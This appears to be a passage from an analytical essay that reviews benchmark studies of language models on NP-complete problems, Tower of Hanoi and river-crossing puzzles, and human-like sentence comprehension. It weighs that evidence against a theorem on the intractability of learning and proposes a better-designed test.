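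In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ruled out lucky guesses by making the model write out a solution, which a program checked. They gave ten models twelve NP-complete problems at ten levels of difficulty, with 90 puzzles per level and no tools. On satisfiability with three-part conditions, most of the models they accessed online solved at least 80% of the puzzles at the lowest level and almost none at the highest. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, declined most slowly but still ended at 15% or less. As the puzzles got larger, the strongest models at first wrote longer chains of thought and then shorter ones. In its failed attempts, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes skipped checks as too time-consuming, repeated the same step, or reused parts of the worked example in the prompt.

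Intractability could produce curves like these, but so could other causes. Yang and colleagues used models' results to calibrate the levels, so that success would be above 90% at level one and below 10% at level ten. They regard this as a check on levels that experts had already chosen, but it means the collapse by level ten is partly a result of where they set that level. They also left out problems in P, because a model with tools could solve those by running a program. Without easy problems for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models failed because the search was hard or because they lost track of a long list.

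Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* by pairing twelve NP-complete problems with similar problems in P, much as the dinner host's three-person conditions pair with her two-person ones. A language model repeatedly rewrote each problem as a story until a panel of four other models failed to solve it or ten rounds had passed. Twelve models then wrote a program for each of the 2,114 resulting versions, and a version counted as solved only if the program passed every test. The models solved 63.8% of the versions in P and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 94.4% and 68.4%.

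The gap is large, but the difficulty of the search explains only part of it. Running a program that tries every possibility may take exponential time, but writing one is not NP-hard, so a model stopped by intractability would write correct programs that run too slowly. Timeouts account for only 22.7% of the failures on NP-complete problems, however. Crashes account for 44.1%, and nearly half of all crashes came from malformed or unfinished code. Raising the time limit from one second to ten added only 3.4 percentage points. Complexity may still have contributed indirectly, because a model told about the time limit may try a faster method and get it wrong.

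Wording mattered about as much as complexity. The table compares the original problems with their final disguised versions, averaged over the twelve models.

| | Original wording | Final disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in P | 86.0% | 56.4% |
| NP-complete problems | 61.4% | 41.9% |

Disguising an easy problem lowered the models' scores by 29.6 points, while switching from an easy problem to its NP-complete partner in the original wording lowered them by 24.6. The models also did worse on some easy problems than on some NP-complete ones, solving 26.7% of the versions of an edge-colouring problem in P but 64.4% of the versions of an NP-complete matching problem. The absolute scores are probably lower than they would be with ordinary wording, because Sayeedi and colleagues kept rewriting the problems to make models fail.

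These scores don't limit what a model can do with a solver. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that accuracy on NP-hard puzzles fell as the puzzles grew, but fell most slowly when the model only had to translate the puzzle into a form that a solver could read. Translation work grows only in proportion to the puzzle's length. But GPT-4o translated so unreliably that it found the best answer for fewer than 5% of colouring puzzles with 12 or 15 points, which are very small for a solver.

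Random satisfiability puzzles can separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) tests models on puzzles with different numbers of three-part conditions per variable. The puzzles are hardest at about 4.27 conditions per variable. If a model fails because it loses track of long lists, its accuracy should keep falling as conditions are added, whereas if it fails because the search is hard, its accuracy should recover well past that ratio.

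However, a model could do well on this test without searching for a solution. Nearly all short lists have a solution and nearly all long ones don't, so a model that only counted the conditions could answer "yes" below 4.27 and "no" above it. Like a model that really searched, it would be right almost everywhere except near 4.27. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) therefore asks whether accuracy reliably measures reasoning on such puzzles. Requiring the model to give a solution exposes this shortcut on lists that have one.

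### Puzzles that are only long

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the most widely discussed test of this kind, mostly measured something other than computational intractability. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles, each in increasing sizes. Accuracy on each puzzle eventually fell to zero, and shortly before that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

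One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. The number of moves grows exponentially, but finding them doesn't require any search. On every other turn the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always cycling in the same direction, and on the remaining turns the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The solution is long but each move is easy to find, so a failure to write it out is no evidence about NP-hard problems.

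A small, constant error rate is enough to produce a collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time. It would solve the puzzle without a mistake 88% of the time with seven discs and 36% of the time with ten, but almost never with fifteen. Van Rooij and colleagues cite research showing that when abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models, the cause is often how researchers score the answers. Scoring can also produce a sudden collapse if a single wrong move makes the whole answer count as wrong.

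Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest towers needed more text than the models could write. He also pointed out that another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for fifteen discs, instead of the moves themselves, several models wrote one.

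Both objections are right about the largest puzzles, but they don't explain failures on smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves and written out on half a page. A likely explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and this version of the river crossing does not. If so, the result agrees with what Sayeedi and colleagues found when they disguised familiar problems, and it is evidence that these models relied on familiarity, not that they had reached a computational limit.

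### Right answers and human answers

A model could solve all these puzzles and still not answer as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues cite tests as evidence that models are not human-like, including one that Dentella and colleagues published in 2024 as *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. Dentella and colleagues asked seven models and 400 people the same questions about short, simple texts, repeating each question several times. The models as a group did no better than chance and often changed their answers, while the people did much better. Newer models have long since replaced those seven, so the study is evidence about the systems of its time, not about what training can achieve.

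Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, found that GPT-5 did better than people on questions about sentences that people tend to misread. One of them was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did the man hunt the deer?" The correct answer is "no", but readers tend to think he did. Across seven kinds of difficult sentence, people averaged 28.3% correct, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6% at its lowest reasoning effort and 88.9% at its highest.

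"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that one can ignore any head injury. In one study, people answered questions about sentences like this correctly only 28% of the time, while GPT-5, at its lowest effort setting, did so 83% of the time. People scored so low partly because they saw the words one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. A program that imitated people under these conditions would have to answer most of the questions incorrectly, so the study shows that more accurate answers can be less human. It doesn't show that GPT-5 understands English better than people do, because GPT-5 had the whole sentence available throughout.

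The pattern of errors is a better sign of human-likeness than the number of errors, and the evidence on this pattern is mixed. Larger models tended to agree more closely with people about which kinds of sentence were hardest. o4-mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, although a high correlation is easier to get by chance with only seven kinds of sentence. But the strongest models had much more trouble with sentences that are easy to misread, like the one about the deer, than with sentences that are just hard to keep in mind, while people found both about equally hard. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models have more working memory than people but still find it difficult to discard a first interpretation, though they have not tested this.

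AI-by-Learning, the learning problem in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, cannot capture any of these differences. It accepts any answer that people might give, so both right and wrong answers to these questions would count as human-like.

Language models can also reach correct answers by guessing rather than reasoning. *Unreasonable effectiveness of LLM reasoning* (2025) studied questions about the order and timing of events. In an earlier method, a language model turned a text into a timeline and then answered questions from the timeline. The researchers replaced the second step with a program that followed exact rules. They expected fewer mistakes, but the scores did not improve. The language model did make mistakes in reasoning, but it also guessed correctly on other questions, so the effect on its score was small. The authors conclude that correct answers are not a measure of reasoning.

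That conclusion has little bearing on the dispute about learning, because AI-by-Learning is about which answers a program gives, not how it finds them. A program that uses a shortcut still succeeds as long as the shortcut works on new questions from the same source.

### What makes a question hard for a model

If computational complexity explained which ordinary questions models get wrong, it should show up in comparisons of hard and easy questions. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* for school mathematics, logic puzzles and a set of questions about what pronouns refer to. They estimated the difficulty b of each question from the answers of thousands of models, assuming that a model of ability θ is right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))). A language model then proposed differences between the hard and easy questions, and the researchers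 kept those that best predicted difficulty on other questions.

In school mathematics, questions were harder if each result fed into the next calculation. In logic puzzles, they were harder if the solver had to put at least five things in order. This ordering requirement raised the difficulty measure b by 1.43 on average, enough to lower a model's chance of being right from 80% to about 49%. Pronoun questions were harder if the answer depended on an unstated event in a chain of causes.

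These features resemble computational complexity only loosely. The number of steps and the number of things to arrange are measures of size, and a fast program can solve much larger problems of this kind. The features fit better with the claim that a language model does too little computation per answer than with the claim that answering is NP-hard. The pronoun questions are a sentence or two long and depend on knowledge of the world, so they are closer to Fodor's concern than to Ristad's long chains of pronouns. Cui and colleagues measured difficulty only for models, so their results don't show that people find the same questions hard.

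Errors in a test's reference answers also limit what it can measure. The same researchers found that about 1% of the mathematics questions seemed to have a faulty reference answer, and these questions appeared to be by far the hardest. A model that answered every other question correctly would still be marked wrong about 1% of the time.

### Why a high score cannot settle the dispute

Scores on broad examinations have risen quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan and colleagues published in early 2025, contains 2,500 questions by specialists in subjects from mathematics to classics. In their paper, the best score on the questions without images was 13.4%. Wikipedia's table gave a best score of 61.4% in September 2026. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may not cover the same questions or conditions. The first score was also low by design, because Phan and colleagues had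 rejected questions that the models of the time could answer.

An optimist can fairly cite this rise as an example of errors falling on questions chosen to be difficult. It also counts against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even their theorem's low standard, which requires only slightly more success than guessing. Most of the questions need an exact answer that guessing would almost never produce. But a specialist examination is a poor sample of human behaviour. Most people would get nearly every question wrong, so a program that scored 61.4% would be answering very differently from them.

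No score of this kind can refute the theorem, which describes how the number of steps needed for learning grows as questions get longer without limit. Suppose one learning method takes n³ steps for questions of length n and another takes 2^(n/10). At n = 200, the exponential method is faster, taking about one million steps to the other's eight million. At n = 1,000, the n³ method needs a billion steps and the exponential method about 10^30. Someone who tested both only on questions of up to length 200 would choose the exponential method, although it is far slower on much longer questions.

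A low score can't confirm the theorem either, because the engineers may just have chosen an unsuitable method, used too little data or stopped training too early. The theorem also covers every possible source of examples, but a test uses only one.

Tests are even less able to check the prediction that a system will make errors in exponentially many situations. If a model answered 2,500 random questions without a mistake, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence that it would be wrong about fewer than 0.12% of questions from the same source. That small share can still include exponentially many questions. Tests can estimate only the share of questions that a system gets wrong, so a prediction about test results has to be about that share.

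### A test that would bear on the dispute

A more useful test would measure how the error rate changes as natural questions get longer and depend on more background knowledge. The answer to "Is the corner shop open?", for example, may depend on one fact or on several. Researchers could collect real questions that people had asked someone who knew their affairs, along with the letters, calendars and notes that person could consult. Readers would then mark which facts each answer depended on.

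This would give three measurements for each question: its length, the total amount of background, and the number of relevant facts that must be considered together. The researchers could then compare questions that differed in only one of these. If errors rose when only the amount of background increased, the model would have trouble finding the relevant facts. If errors rose when only the number of relevant facts increased, it would have trouble combining them.

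Several people would have to answer each question from the same records, with as much time as they wanted. Their responses would show which answers are acceptable, how often people give each one, and where people fail. The questions would have to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. At least two readers would need to check each reference answer, because faulty reference answers would hide further progress once errors became rare. Models with tools should have separate scores.

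The researchers should train models of the same design with different amounts of computation, and measure how much they need to keep errors at, say, 10% as the number of relevant facts grows. Plotting the errors of one model would not be enough because, as with the Tower of Hanoi, a small error rate per step can add up to what looks like a barrier. Suppose each doubling of the number of facts required ten times as much computation. Going from 4 facts to 16 would then require a hundred times as much, which is a large increase but still polynomial. If each *additional* fact required ten times as much, the same change would require a trillion times as much.

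The polynomial result would contradict the claim that human-level complexity requires astronomical resources, at least over the range tested, though the theorem would still be true of other sources. The exponential result would be strong evidence against the methods tested and weaker evidence against untried methods. But if people's errors rose just as steeply, the difficulty would be in answering the questions, not in learning to answer as people do.

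Researchers might also find that people rarely ask questions that depend on more than a handful of facts at once. The number of relevant facts would then be one of the features van Rooij looks for, which stay small in practice. A learner that handled a handful of facts well would be good enough for nearly everything people ask, however quickly the resources it needed grew with more facts.
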